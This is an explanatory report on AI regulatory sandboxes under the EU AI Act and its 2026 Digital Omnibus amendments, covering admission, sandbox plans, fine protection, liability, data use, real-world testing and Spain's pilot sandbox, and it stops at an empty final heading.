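# AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act: help with compliance or exemption from the rules

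## What an AI Act sandbox is and how a company goes through one

An AI regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a company develops and tests an AI system under the supervision of a public authority, for a limited time, before putting it on the market. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires every member state to have at least one sandbox by 2 August 2027. Companies join voluntarily. In other fields, authorities often use sandboxes to lift a rule for the length of a trial, so people may expect the same here. The AI Act's sandboxes mainly offer help with compliance. Officials explain what the law requires of a particular system and supervise the company while it tries to comply. Whether this help also amounts to some degree of exemption depends on details, many of which the EU settled only in the second half of 2026.

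### The duties a participant is preparing for

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. The European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) shows the risk levels as a pyramid. The top level consists of practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring. The next level down is high-risk systems, followed by systems subject to transparency duties (for instance, a chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are talking to a machine). The bottom level is the large mass of software that the Act does not regulate.

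Sandboxes matter most for high-risk systems, because these carry the heaviest duties. A system can be high-risk because it is a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring. The provider, meaning whoever develops the system or has it developed and markets it under their own name, must manage its risks throughout its life, control the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, and design it for logging, human oversight, accuracy and security. Before selling the system, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets these requirements. Either the provider or an outside organisation called a notified body does the check, depending on the case.

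Technical standards should make this easier, but they are late. A system that conforms to a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the law unless someone shows otherwise. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the Commission asked the European standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Without those standards, an authority's opinion is more useful to a company that wants to know what "adequate" human oversight means for its own product.

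The delay also led the EU to change dates in the Act itself. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, cites late standards and late national preparations as reasons compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin's briefing *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) lists the sandbox deadline among the dates that moved.

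| Obligation | Original date | Date since the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| At least one AI regulatory sandbox per member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk systems in the uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk systems in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Under the original timetable, the sandboxes and the first high-risk duties would have started on the same day, leaving companies no time to practise complying beforehand. Under the new dates, a hiring-software company has four months to do so and a medical-device company has a year, or longer where a member state opens its sandbox early.

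### From financial technology to Article 57

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority pioneered the regulatory sandbox in 2015 to let firms try out new financial products on a small scale under its supervision. Authorities in other sectors and countries copied the idea, but the term doesn't refer to a single legal model. On 4 December 2026 the EU's member states agreed a non-binding recommendation on common principles for sandboxes of every kind, which the Commission had proposed in September. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports the Council's statement that sandboxes can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) reads the Commission's proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

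The AI Act's definition is narrower. Article 3(55), which a June 2025 paper from the Brussels institute FARI quotes in full, describes "a concrete and controlled framework set up by a competent authority" in which providers and prospective providers can develop, train, validate and test an innovative AI system. They follow a sandbox plan for a limited time under regulatory supervision, and may test in real-world conditions where appropriate. The definition does not mention suspending any rule. Article 57 requires the authority to provide guidance, supervision and support in identifying risks and in testing whether the measures against them work.

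FARI pointed out that the Act opens sandboxes to any provider that meets the entry criteria, although one of the sandboxes' main aims is to help with compliance. Providers of systems in the lowest risk category have almost nothing to comply with, so in practice sandboxes are for high-risk systems and those whose classification is in doubt.

### Who wrote the procedure, and when

Articles 57 and 58 only outline a sandbox project. Article 58 requires the European Commission to set out the rest in an implementing act, a binding measure that fills in the details of an EU law. The Commission released a draft of the act, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), in December 2025 and took comments through its consultation, *Regulatory Sandboxes*, until 13 January 2026.

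The act was still missing in April 2026, when the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) listed its absence among the main obstacles to opening sandboxes by that August. The paper also argued that common rules mattered because national authorities enforce the Act with unequal resources and providers might deliberately pick the less stringent sandboxes. After the Omnibus had changed the provisions on which the act rests, the Commission adopted the final version, Regulation (EU) 2026/2487, on 10 November 2026 and published it the next day. *KI-forordningen* (2026), from the Norwegian tracker of EU law Europalov, reproduces its 26 recitals, the numbered reasons that precede the articles. Recitals are not binding by themselves, but they show where the Commission's position moved after December. The steps below come from the draft's articles, with the changes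 that the final recitals reveal.

### Getting in

Suppose a small company is building software that ranks job applicants. The software is high-risk because hiring is on the Annex III list, and the company is unsure how much a recruiter must be able to see and override.

A company first submits a form describing itself and its project. Under the European Commission's draft, the applicant had to be a public or private provider or prospective provider. Its system could not yet be on the market or in service, except that a system already on sale qualified if the provider was going to modify it substantially. The company could apply together with a deployer, such as an employer that wants to use the software. A firm with no office or branch in the EU had to pay a fee and have an authorised representative there whom the authorities could hold responsible and liable.

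Eligibility does not secure a place. The draft told authorities to weigh at least five selection criteria:

- the applicant's need for a sandbox, because of specific regulatory or practical challenges;
- how much regulators could learn from the project and apply elsewhere, including the expected benefit to the sector;
- its contribution to the public interest, to society and to EU policy;
- the maturity and economic viability of the proposal;
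- the innovative character of the AI system.

Two of these, learning and public interest, concern the project's benefits to others. An authority with ten places and fifty applicants could reasonably turn away a company whose problem is real but legally routine, so a sandbox is not a general compliance service.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, objected to the fourth criterion, economic viability, in its *Formal comments on the draft Commission Implementing Regulation* of 6 March 2026. It doubted that authorities could judge economic viability at all, noted that the AI Act contains no such criterion, and asked for objective measures if the Commission kept it. The EDPS also wanted authorities to consider a project's objectives and the need to involve other regulators when selecting projects. Otherwise, an authority might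 admit a project and only later discover that it did not fit the authority's priorities or resources.

The final recitals, published on Europalov, no longer mention viability. They refer instead to maturity, which authorities may weigh against their own capacity. Competitiveness remains as one factor that may count towards the public interest. The recitals also broaden innovation to include new methods of complying with the law or protecting fundamental rights, as well as new technology, which could help the hiring company. Authorities may add their own criteria if these are reasonable, proportionate and justified. They may also focus on chosen sectors from time to time, especially in the early phases, when capacity is short.

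Small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups, have priority if they meet the criteria and have an office or branch in the EU. They also take part free of charge, apart from exceptional costs, which the authority must warn them about in advance. The European Commission's draft allowed authorities to charge larger companies a fee proportionate to the costs incurred. The final recitals let authorities charge the actual cost and extend the small-firm terms to public bodies. Unlike the draft, they also cover whether free regulatory advice is a subsidy under the EU's State aid rules. Under the recitals, guidance and supervision are typically an exercise of public powers and not an economic service, but the State aid rules still apply to any economic services a sandbox provides.

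The draft gave authorities three months to tell an applicant the outcome, with a right of appeal under national law. The final recitals specify that the appeal may concern eligibility or the selection itself, and that the applicant has a right to a hearing, to see the file and to receive reasons. On the calendar above, if an authority opened its sandbox on the last permitted day and took the full three months, a company in the hiring business would learn of its admission only one month before the high-risk duties began.

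### The plan and the supervised work

Once the company has a place in the sandbox, it negotiates a sandbox plan with the authority. Later steps refer back to this plan, and the company's protection from fines depends on following it. The European Commission's draft required the plan to cover at least the system, a timeline with an end date, the objectives and activities, and the legal requirements under examination. The plan also had to state whether the work involves personal data and, where the risks called for them, set safeguards and a procedure for reporting serious incidents. If the project includes testing in the real world, the test plan forms part of the sandbox plan. Both sides must agree to any later change.

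The list of legal requirements determines which questions the authority will help with. The draft left participants responsible for complying with any EU law that the sandbox does not supervise. If our hiring company put human oversight and bias testing in the plan but left out cybersecurity, it would have to work out cybersecurity alone.

The draft also called for the company to identify at this stage, as best it could, which information in the plan might be confidential. The presumption was that authorities could disclose anything left unmarked, so a start-up without a lawyer could easily reveal more than it meant to.

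The final recitals call for data protection authorities to take part in the sandbox and supervise whenever a project processes personal data, as applicant-ranking software does when it uses CVs. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) had also wanted each plan to specify the categories of data and the safeguards. It asked for a recital stating that a sandbox project still needs a valid legal basis under data protection law, since Article 59 of the Act has special rules only for reusing personal data in certain public-interest projects. The final recitals contain no such statement. The EDPS had more success with its request for closer cooperation with bodies that protect fundamental rights. Under the text on Europalov, authorities should involve those bodies, as appropriate, when a project touches on their field.

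The rules give the least detail about the supervised work, since it depends on the plan. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a sandbox can be physical, digital or a mixture, and can take physical products as well as software. The final recitals encourage authorities to offer test facilities or refer participants to them, drawing on EU-funded networks such as the Testing and Experimentation Facilities and the AI Factories. Notified bodies may also be involved if this does not compromise their later role as assessors. Under the draft, the authority kept secure records and could demand further information. A project's length depended on its complexity, the authority's capacity, and whether it covered the whole conformity assessment or only part of it. The two sides could agree on an extension no later than 30 days before the planned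 end.

### Suspension

Article 57(11) of the Act allows the authority to temporarily or permanently stop the testing, or the company's participation, if the work reveals significant risks to health, safety or fundamental rights that cannot be effectively mitigated. If the ranking software kept marking down older applicants and no correction worked, the authority could end the project.

The European Commission's draft added two more grounds, a breach of the conditions in the sandbox plan and a reasoned request from the participant. It listed all three under cases where "no mitigation is possible", though that description doesn't fit a company that simply wants to leave. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the draft didn't clearly distinguish "suspension" from "termination". It asked the Commission to state clearly that authorities must notify the AI Office, the Commission's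 own AI regulator, of both temporary and permanent suspensions.

### Leaving, and what becomes public

A company that finishes can obtain two documents, a written proof and an exit report. In the European Commission's draft, the written proof recorded the activities the company completed successfully, the legal requirements the authority evaluated, and whether the project reached its end. The exit report covers the same points and adds the regulatory questions that arose, how the parties resolved them, any serious incidents, and lessons for similar cases. Under the draft, the authority had two months to deliver the report. Neither document is an approval to sell the system, but the final recitals say that the bodies that later check the system should take both into account.

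Published exit reports help companies that did not get a place in a sandbox. If the participant agrees, the authority posts its report on a single EU website for sandboxes. The draft also allowed authorities to publish key findings, without confidential information, and did not require consent for this. The EDPS asked whether this second power applied only when a participant had refused full publication. The answer matters to a company that wants the advice but would prefer that its competitors not read about its difficulties. Under the final recitals on Europalov, published reports should appear in at least one official EU language, preferably one that many foreign providers understand.

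Under the draft, if a market surveillance authority (the body that polices products already on sale) investigated the system after the sandbox project closed, the sandbox authority had to hand over information about it on request, including information not in the exit documents. A company deciding how open to be in the sandbox should therefore expect that what it discloses could later reach investigators.

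Each authority also writes an annual report for the AI Office and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states coordinate. The draft required authorities to publish these reports online, but, as the EDPS noted, publishing abstracts is enough under the Act. Under the final recitals, the Board and the Commission should evaluate the sandboxes together and may delegate this to an independent body.

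### Who may run a sandbox

A member state can meet its national obligation through a joint sandbox with other countries, provided the coverage is equivalent to a national one, and it may add sectoral, regional or local sandboxes. The final recitals also encourage pilots before a country has formally named its authorities, which is how Spain got started early. Authorities can vary their paperwork only slightly. Under the December draft, they were to take the Board's templates into account. Under the final recitals on Europalov, they should apply the templates and adjust them only where strictly necessary, which is the Commission's main answer to the worry about companies shopping for the easiest sandbox.

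The EDPS may run a sandbox for AI systems that the EU's own institutions provide. The Omnibus added Article 57(3a), which also allows the AI Office to set up a sandbox at EU level, in close cooperation with the national authorities concerned. The draft implementing act covered only sandboxes under the first three paragraphs of Article 57, but the final version also covers the EU-level sandbox, so the same procedure applies to it.

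This sandbox is only for the systems in Article 75(1) of the Act, which puts certain systems under the AI Office's supervision, so a company can't choose it just because it dislikes its national authority. These are mainly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model, such as a chatbot from the developer of the underlying language model. The Commission's Omnibus proposal also included AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. The hiring company could not use this sandbox if it had built its software on somebody else's model.

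Small firms have priority in the EU-level sandbox too, as do small mid-caps, which are companies that have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU justified helping mid-caps by saying that they face similar administrative burdens to smaller firms. The priority seems a little odd given the sandbox's scope, because few small companies train a general-purpose model and then build products on it. The August 2027 deadline applies to the member states and not to the AI Office, which doesn't have to open a sandbox.

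## What participants are spared and what they still owe

Suppose the hiring company from the previous section is a start-up with annual turnover of €2 million. In 2028, when the high-risk duties for hiring software apply, it joins a national sandbox and tests its ranking software with an employer. The software turns out to rank applicants over 50 below equally qualified younger ones. What the start-up owes, and to whom, depends on when the bias appears, what the sandbox plan covered, and whether any applicant missed out on a job because of it.

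### Protection from fines

Under Article 57(12), authorities may not impose administrative fines on a participant for infringing the AI Act if it observes the sandbox plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, with the 2026 amendments). Good faith suggests that an honest attempt is enough, even if it fails. If the authority advised the start-up to compare rankings across age groups, and the start-up did so with a method that proved too weak, it should be safe. If it skipped the comparison to save two weeks, it would lose the protection.

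Authorities keep their other powers, including the power under Article 57(11) to demand corrections or stop the test. They must use any discretion the law gives them to support innovation, which may mean responding more gently to a problem, but they can't waive a duty. Article 99(1) also lets member states provide for warnings and non-monetary measures, and Article 57(12) doesn't rule these out. In the EU-level sandbox, the protection from fines also doesn't cover the daily penalty payments that the AI Office can impose, for example to make a company cooperate with an investigation, because the Omnibus treats these separately from fines.

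The paragraph doesn't make it entirely clear who is protected from fines. It begins with "providers and prospective providers", but its conditions for escaping fines mention only prospective providers. Read literally, it might not protect a company that already sells its system. The wider reading seems better, since sandboxes are open to both groups, but the European Parliament and the Council of the EU didn't fix the wording when they rewrote much of Article 57 in 2026. The paragraph doesn't mention deployers, such as the employer in our example.

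Article 99 caps fines at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices, €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false or misleading information. The higher figure in each pair applies to large companies, and the lower applies to small and medium-sized ones. Our start-up therefore risks fines of at most €140,000, €60,000 and €20,000 respectively. The Omnibus extended the lower figure to small mid-caps, except for banned practices.

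Article 57(12) can also protect participants from fines under other laws, which may be worth more to a small company. Fines under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can reach €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher, with no reduced ceiling for small firms. A proportionate fine for our start-up would be far below that but could easily exceed €60,000. The protection applies if the authority responsible for the other law was actively involved in supervising the system and gave guidance on compliance. Article 57(10) only guarantees that data protection authorities will be involved. If one attends the meetings but never gives guidance, the start-up remains exposed, so it should ask for guidance in writing.

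The AI Act may not stop a data protection authority from imposing a fine. Under the amended Article 2(7), the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected except through Articles 4a and 59, so an authority could argue that it keeps all its powers despite Article 57(12). The start-up could reply that Article 57(12) is newer and more specific, and that its promise about "other Union law" would be worth little if it excluded the law that AI developers meet most often. The start-up's argument seems to me to fit the law's purpose better than its wording, and only a court can settle the question.

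Protection should at least hold across borders, since Article 58(2)(g), in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER VI*, calls for participation to have the same legal effects throughout the EU. A company that followed Spanish guidance should therefore not be fined in Germany for the same conduct. This adds to the European Parliamentary Research Service's concern that providers will seek out lenient sandboxes.

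### How much there is to fine

Most work in a sandbox could not lead to a fine under the AI Act anyway. Article 2(8), in the Emerging Technology Observatory's collection of AI laws, excludes from the Act research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. If the start-up finds the age bias while running its software on old CVs in its own office, it has not broken the AI Act, whether or not it is in a sandbox, although the GDPR does apply to the CVs.

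Real-world testing, by contrast, does relieve the start-up of a duty, but only temporarily. Under Article 3(57), a test on real applicants doesn't count as placing a system on the market or putting it into service if it meets the conditions in Article 57 or 60. The start-up can therefore run the test before completing a conformity assessment. This relief is also available outside sandboxes. If the test breaks the conditions, an authority could argue that the start-up has put an unassessed high-risk system into service. Article 60 is not on the list of duties in Article 99(4), so a fine for breaching it alone would depend on national penalty rules.

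A company that breaks those conditions will often have broken its sandbox plan too, and so lost its protection under Article 57(12). That protection is most useful when a company followed the authority's advice and the advice was wrong, for instance if the authority approved a consent form that left out something the law requires. Such protection is valuable while most of the technical standards are missing.

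The same applies to banned practices, which remain banned during tests. Suppose the start-up adds a feature that infers emotions from video interviews. The Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace, except for medical and safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines apply the ban to recruitment. The protection from fines in Article 57(12) has no exception for banned practices, so a start-up that relied in good faith on mistaken advice could avoid a fine, but it would still have to remove the feature.

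When a company brings a system already on sale into a sandbox to modify it substantially, the version on sale remains subject to the AI Act. The company could therefore be fined over that version, and the reference to "prospective providers" makes it unclear whether the sandbox's protection from fines applies. The Act's transition dates may help such a company more than the sandbox does. Under the amended Article 111(2), most hiring software launched before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. Until then, a start-up that launches such software in November 2027 is spared more than any sandbox participant.

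### Liability for harm

Participants remain liable for damage that their experiments cause to third parties. Article 57(12) leaves the basis for a claim to other EU and national law, so a job applicant rejected because of a participant's software has to find a law that covers the loss.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will not help much. It treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable, without proof of fault, when a defect causes death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage or data loss. Discrimination and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves, so a rejected applicant would normally have no claim. Member states must have national rules in place by 9 December 2026, covering products placed on the market or put into service after that date.

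A patient injured during a test of diagnostic software would have a better case. The manufacturer might argue that the product was not yet on the market, which is a defence under the directive. But the AI Act's rule that a test is not a market launch applies only under that Act. The directive has its own definitions, which can cover software supplied free of charge for commercial use, so the defence could fail.

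The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, leaving claims based on fault largely to national law.

Our applicants would mainly rely on equality law. The EU's Employment Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits age discrimination in recruitment. Once an applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant has to disprove it. The obvious defendant is the employer, which may try to recover its losses from the start-up under their contract. Applicants may also have claims against the start-up under national law, or under the GDPR if it handled their data unlawfully. A court might accept compliance with the sandbox plan as evidence that the start-up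 took reasonable care, but Article 57(12) does not make compliance a defence.

This liability could discourage small firms from joining, but relieving them of it would leave the applicants to bear the losses from an experiment run for someone else's benefit. Insurance seems a better answer, though the sandbox provisions don't require it.

### What an exit report proves

Participants can use the written proof and the exit report as evidence of compliance. Under Article 57(7), notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take both "positively into account", with the aim of speeding up conformity assessment to a reasonable extent.

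Under Recital 19 of the European Commission's draft implementing act, leaving a sandbox gives no presumption of conformity, and taking part does not amount to approval to sell. Under Article 6 of the draft, neither document has the legal effect of a declaration of conformity, the provider's formal statement that its system complies.

The recital gives no reasons, but some are easy to see. An authority examines a particular version of a system against the requirements in the sandbox plan. If the start-up's plan covered age bias but left out cybersecurity, a presumption for the whole system would include cybersecurity even though nobody had checked it. By contrast, the presumption that comes with a harmonised standard covers only the requirements in that standard, and any company can use the standard. A presumption from sandboxes would also give companies another reason to choose a lenient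 sandbox.

Faster conformity assessment has little benefit for hiring software, because the start-up assesses the software itself. According to the Omnibus's recitals, biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems whose assessment can involve a notified body. The exit report is more likely to matter later, if a market surveillance authority asks why the start-up considered its bias testing adequate.

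The report records serious incidents, which the Act defines to include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. Unlawful age discrimination during the test would probably qualify. If the report also describes a successful correction, the start-up has good evidence of diligence, but if the bias was still there at the end, the authority has evidence that the start-up knew about it.

### Personal data and paperwork

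Article 59 does loosen a rule inside sandboxes. It lets participants reuse personal data that somebody lawfully collected for another purpose. The system must serve a substantial public interest in one of the areas listed in the European Commission's *Article 59*:

- public safety and public health
- environmental protection
- sustainable energy
- safe transport and critical infrastructure
- the quality and efficiency of public administration and services

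Hiring is not on the list, though a tool for recruiting civil servants might qualify under the last item. The developer must also show that anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough, keep the personal data in an isolated environment and delete it afterwards. The processing must not lead to decisions affecting the people concerned, a condition that WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) calls particularly challenging. Under Article 59, a developer could train a public-sector tool on past applicants' CVs but could not use that data to rank the same people for a vacancy. All other duties and rights under data protection law continue to apply, according to the European Commission's *Recital 140*.

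Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, is more useful to the start-up and applies both inside and outside sandboxes. It allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The provider may do so only if other data would not suffice, and must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. Age does not count as sensitive data here, so the start-up could investigate its current problem without Article 4a, but it might need the article to check for ethnic bias.

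The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor had reservations about these changes. In a joint opinion on the Omnibus proposal in January 2026, they welcomed EU-level sandboxes but insisted that simpler administration must not weaken fundamental rights. AZOP's *EDPB*, a summary from Croatia's data protection authority, reports that they asked for data protection authorities to be directly involved in these sandboxes. They also wanted sensitive data to be used against bias only in clearly defined cases where the possible harm was serious enough.

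The final Omnibus partly addresses them. Article 58 now requires the implementing act to cover data protection authorities' involvement and supervision. Article 4a has strict conditions, and for systems that are not high-risk it applies only to biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The company doing the processing must still make many of the judgements itself, and supervision will work only if the authorities have enough staff.

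Small firms also get relief from paperwork, again without having to join a sandbox. Article 63 originally let microenterprises comply with parts of the quality management requirement in a simplified way. Since the Omnibus, it has covered all small and medium-sized enterprises without partner or linked enterprises. A start-up can be excluded if a larger company owns a quarter of it. The Commission must write guidelines on which parts firms may simplify, and the level of protection has to stay the same.

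### Testing on real applicants

The start-up could also test its software on real applicants without joining a sandbox. *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the conditions, most of which also apply inside a sandbox.

| | Inside a sandbox | Outside a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The company and the authority agree the test plan as part of the sandbox plan | The market surveillance authority approves the plan; 30 days' silence counts as approval where national law permits |
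| Time limit | The authority may lift the six-month limit | Six months, with a possible six-month extension if the company notifies the authority and gives reasons |
| Informed consent | Required, with a narrow exception for law enforcement | The same |
| Reversible results | Required | Required |
| Protection from fines | Yes, on the conditions in Article 57(12) | No |
| Liability for harm | Remains | Remains |

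Article 76(2), in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 76 Supervision of Testing in Real World Conditions*, lets the sandbox authority lift the time limit and, more surprisingly, the requirement to protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. This is a waiver in the ordinary sense, although a small one. A complicated project might need more than a year, but it is harder to see why it should need less protection for vulnerable people. Article 58(4) reduces the danger by still requiring the authority to agree appropriate safeguards with the participant.

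Under Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, job applicants asked to consent to a test must be told its purpose, conditions and length, and how to have a result reversed or disregarded. They can refuse or withdraw without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage, but someone who needs the job may still worry that refusing will look bad. The employer should therefore offer an equally good route in which recruiters read applications without the software. Consent to the test is separate from consent under data protection law, so the start-up also needs a valid legal basis for using the data.

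The reversibility condition affects how the start-up can design its test, because disregarding a bad ranking does little for an applicant once the employer has given the job to someone else. The safest design would hide the rankings while recruiters choose candidates as usual. But the start-up joined the sandbox to find out how much recruiters need to see and override, and it can't learn that if they don't see the rankings. It could instead show recruiters the rankings and have a second person review every application before the employer rejects anyone.

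If the age bias appears during such a test, the start-up must report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority. It must fix the problem immediately, suspend the test until it can, or end the test. The employer should set the affected rankings aside and review the applications again. In a sandbox, the authority would help the start-up find a solution and could not fine it under the AI Act if it had kept to the plan and the guidance. The start-up would have neither advantage outside a sandbox. Applicants who suffered harm could bring the same claims in both cases.

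### Regulated products and Article 60a

Article 60 originally covered only systems used for the purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring. The Omnibus extended it to products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. Sectoral rules on testing these products still apply.

The Omnibus also created Article 60a, which lets member states allow real-world testing of AI in products covered by Section B of Annex I, including cars, aircraft, trains and now machinery. The AI Act mostly leaves these products to sectoral laws. In its proposal, the European Commission said more real-world testing would benefit key European industries such as carmaking. Member states that choose to allow the tests must adopt a framework, notify the Commission before using it, and require a test plan agreed with the authority.

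ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 60a AI Act Testing of high-risk AI systems* keeps most of the conditions in Article 60, including consent, the time limit and liability. It leaves out approval by silence, registration in the EU database and reversibility. Leaving out reversibility makes sense for a car, because braking can't be undone, but the omission applies to every product in Section B, including those where reversal would be possible.

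Paragraph 6 is harder to interpret. It requires tests to comply with the sectoral law for the product, but also provides that requirements in that law must not obstruct Article 60a where this is "necessary to enable the testing". Suppose a sectoral rule bans unapproved vehicles from public roads. On a narrow reading, the rule still binds the carmaker, and paragraph 6 only confirms that member states may set up testing frameworks. On a broad reading, the rule does not apply if it would make the test impossible.

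The broad reading gives the second sentence more effect but makes the first much weaker. Recital 27 of the Omnibus repeats the conflict without resolving it. If the broad reading is right, carmakers could get a temporary exemption from a sectoral duty without entering an AI regulatory sandbox. They would still need an agreed test plan and a framework that ensures a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

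## Spain's pilot and the first sandboxes elsewhere

Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service ran the EU's first AI regulatory sandbox as a pilot, which closed on 12 June 2026. Spain and the European Commission had presented the project in Brussels in June 2022, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. The pilot was meant to find out what companies need to comply and to turn the findings into guides for everyone else, so it was almost entirely a trial of help with compliance.

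### The rules of the pilot

The Spanish government set the rules for its pilot in *Real Decreto 817/2023*, published in the official gazette (BOE) in November 2023. Because the AI Act was not yet final, the decree used the Council's negotiating position of November 2022 as its benchmark.

Companies and public bodies could apply if they were resident or permanently established in Spain, or belonged to a group led by an organisation based there. A deployer could join only with its provider. The system had to be mature enough to go on the market by the end of the pilot. The decree excluded military systems and several practices that the Act was expected to ban, such as social scoring.

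Each participant agreed a plan with the ministry for meeting requirements much like those now in the Act, including risk management, data quality, logging and human oversight. The participant then assessed its own compliance and defended the result before officials. A company that fell short had three months to fix the problems, or the ministry would end its participation. Participants also had to report on how the changes affected the gender gap, which the Act does not require. Passing had no legal effect outside the pilot.

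The decree gave participants no exemptions. Data protection law applied in full, and a medical-device company still had to pass the usual assessment for its device. Participants were liable for harm from their systems if it resulted from negligence, intent or a breach of the rules. Spain's competition authority, the CNMC (2023), pointed out that competition law also applied, and asked for more concrete selection criteria.

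### Who got in

The ministry opened applications in December 2024, more than a year after the decree. By then the AI Act was in force, but its duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply. The ministry's announcement (2024) offered up to 12 places, all for high-risk systems, although the decree had also allowed general-purpose systems and foundation models. The ministry's slides, *Convocatoria de acceso al entorno controlado de pruebas* (2025), allocate 30 of 100 points to social, business or public impact, 25 to the types of organisation involved, and 20 to innovation. Applicants needed at least half the available points for impact, for innovation and overall.

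The ministry reported 44 applications in *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025), but its provisional decision, *Propuesta de resolución de la convocatoria para el acceso al entorno controlado* (2025), lists 41, of which it accepted 12. Three of the 44 file numbers are missing from the list, so those applications probably dropped out before the evaluation.

In its closing press release, *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the ministry said the 44 applications came from 18 small and medium-sized enterprises, six start-ups and a French company. This can't be right, because the provisional decision names 40 different applicants. In April 2025 the ministry had given the same figures for the firms about to take part, which makes more sense because every application had to include between one and five small firms.

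| Sector | Systems selected in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Essential services | Dedomena: credit scoring from bank transactions; a Galician research foundation: processing transcripts of emergency calls |
| Biometrics | Veridas: age checks at vending machines; Herta Security: facial recognition in crowds |
| Employment | Adevinta Jobs: ranking applicants on the InfoJobs site; Shakers: matching freelancers with projects |
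| Critical infrastructure | Imotion Analytics: detecting incidents in transport; Loradix: cybersecurity for electricity distribution |
| Machinery | Airbus: answering operators' questions about work instructions |
| Medical products | Bit&Brain: help with sleep problems; Tucuvi: monitoring patients by automated phone calls; Made of Genes: predicting metabolic disease |

Officials rejected nine of the 29 because the application didn't show that the system was high-risk. Some of these companies may have wanted free advice, but others may not have known how the law classified their product. A sandbox that admits only high-risk systems can't help a company work out that classification.

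Another eight applications were good enough but were not among the two best in their sector. The Galician health service missed out with 67 points for a tool that searches medical records, while Shakers got in with 54 because there were fewer good applications in the employment sector. Limiting places by sector is a sensible way to learn about many sectors, but it is frustrating for applicants who need help. Even so, nobody qualified in education, justice or migration, so the pilot did not test its guidance on systems in those fields.

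### From training to verification

The ministry described the pilot as having three phases: training and advice, adaptation, and verification. According to the ministry's slides, participants first took classes on each draft guide. The next step was to diagnose where each system fell short and agree on an adaptation plan with weekly goals, a calendar and an estimate of the staff needed. Companies then changed their systems in short cycles, with tests by users.

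For verification, the company assessed itself against each guide and submitted its documents. The plan also called for a simulated conformity assessment involving AESIA (Spain's AI supervisory agency) or other bodies. Finally, the company prepared to monitor the system after launch.

The ministry appointed 40 independent experts to advise participants, but only in June 2025, two months after the pilot began. The data protection agency, the Bank of Spain and the aviation safety agency were also involved, according to a ministry press release of December 2025. A company with a credit-scoring system could therefore hear from more than one of the authorities that might later investigate it.

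### The guides

In December 2025, AESIA published 16 guides: two introductions, 13 technical guides and a manual for a set of checklists. Most of the technical guides cover a single duty, such as human oversight, cybersecurity or reporting serious incidents. In the second introduction, AESIA (2025) matches each duty of providers and deployers to the guide that covers it, so an employer using hiring software can go straight to the guides on human oversight, record-keeping and incidents.

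The ministry drafted the guides before the pilot began. Participants worked with these drafts, and they, the expert advisers and the authorities all contributed to the published versions. The guides use hypothetical examples throughout, including an insulin pump, a system for deciding promotions and one for detecting false police reports. They do not explain what Adevinta had to change in its ranking of job applicants.

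AESIA reports that the guides helped participants prepare for the law and improve their internal quality and security systems, but it gives no figures. The guides came out six months before the pilot closed, so the first edition can't include lessons from the final stages. They are not binding, and AESIA promised to revise them as standards appeared and once the EU had adopted the Digital Omnibus. Much of what Airbus learned about the Act's requirements may no longer apply directly to machinery makers, because machinery now falls mostly under sectoral law.

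### What the results are worth

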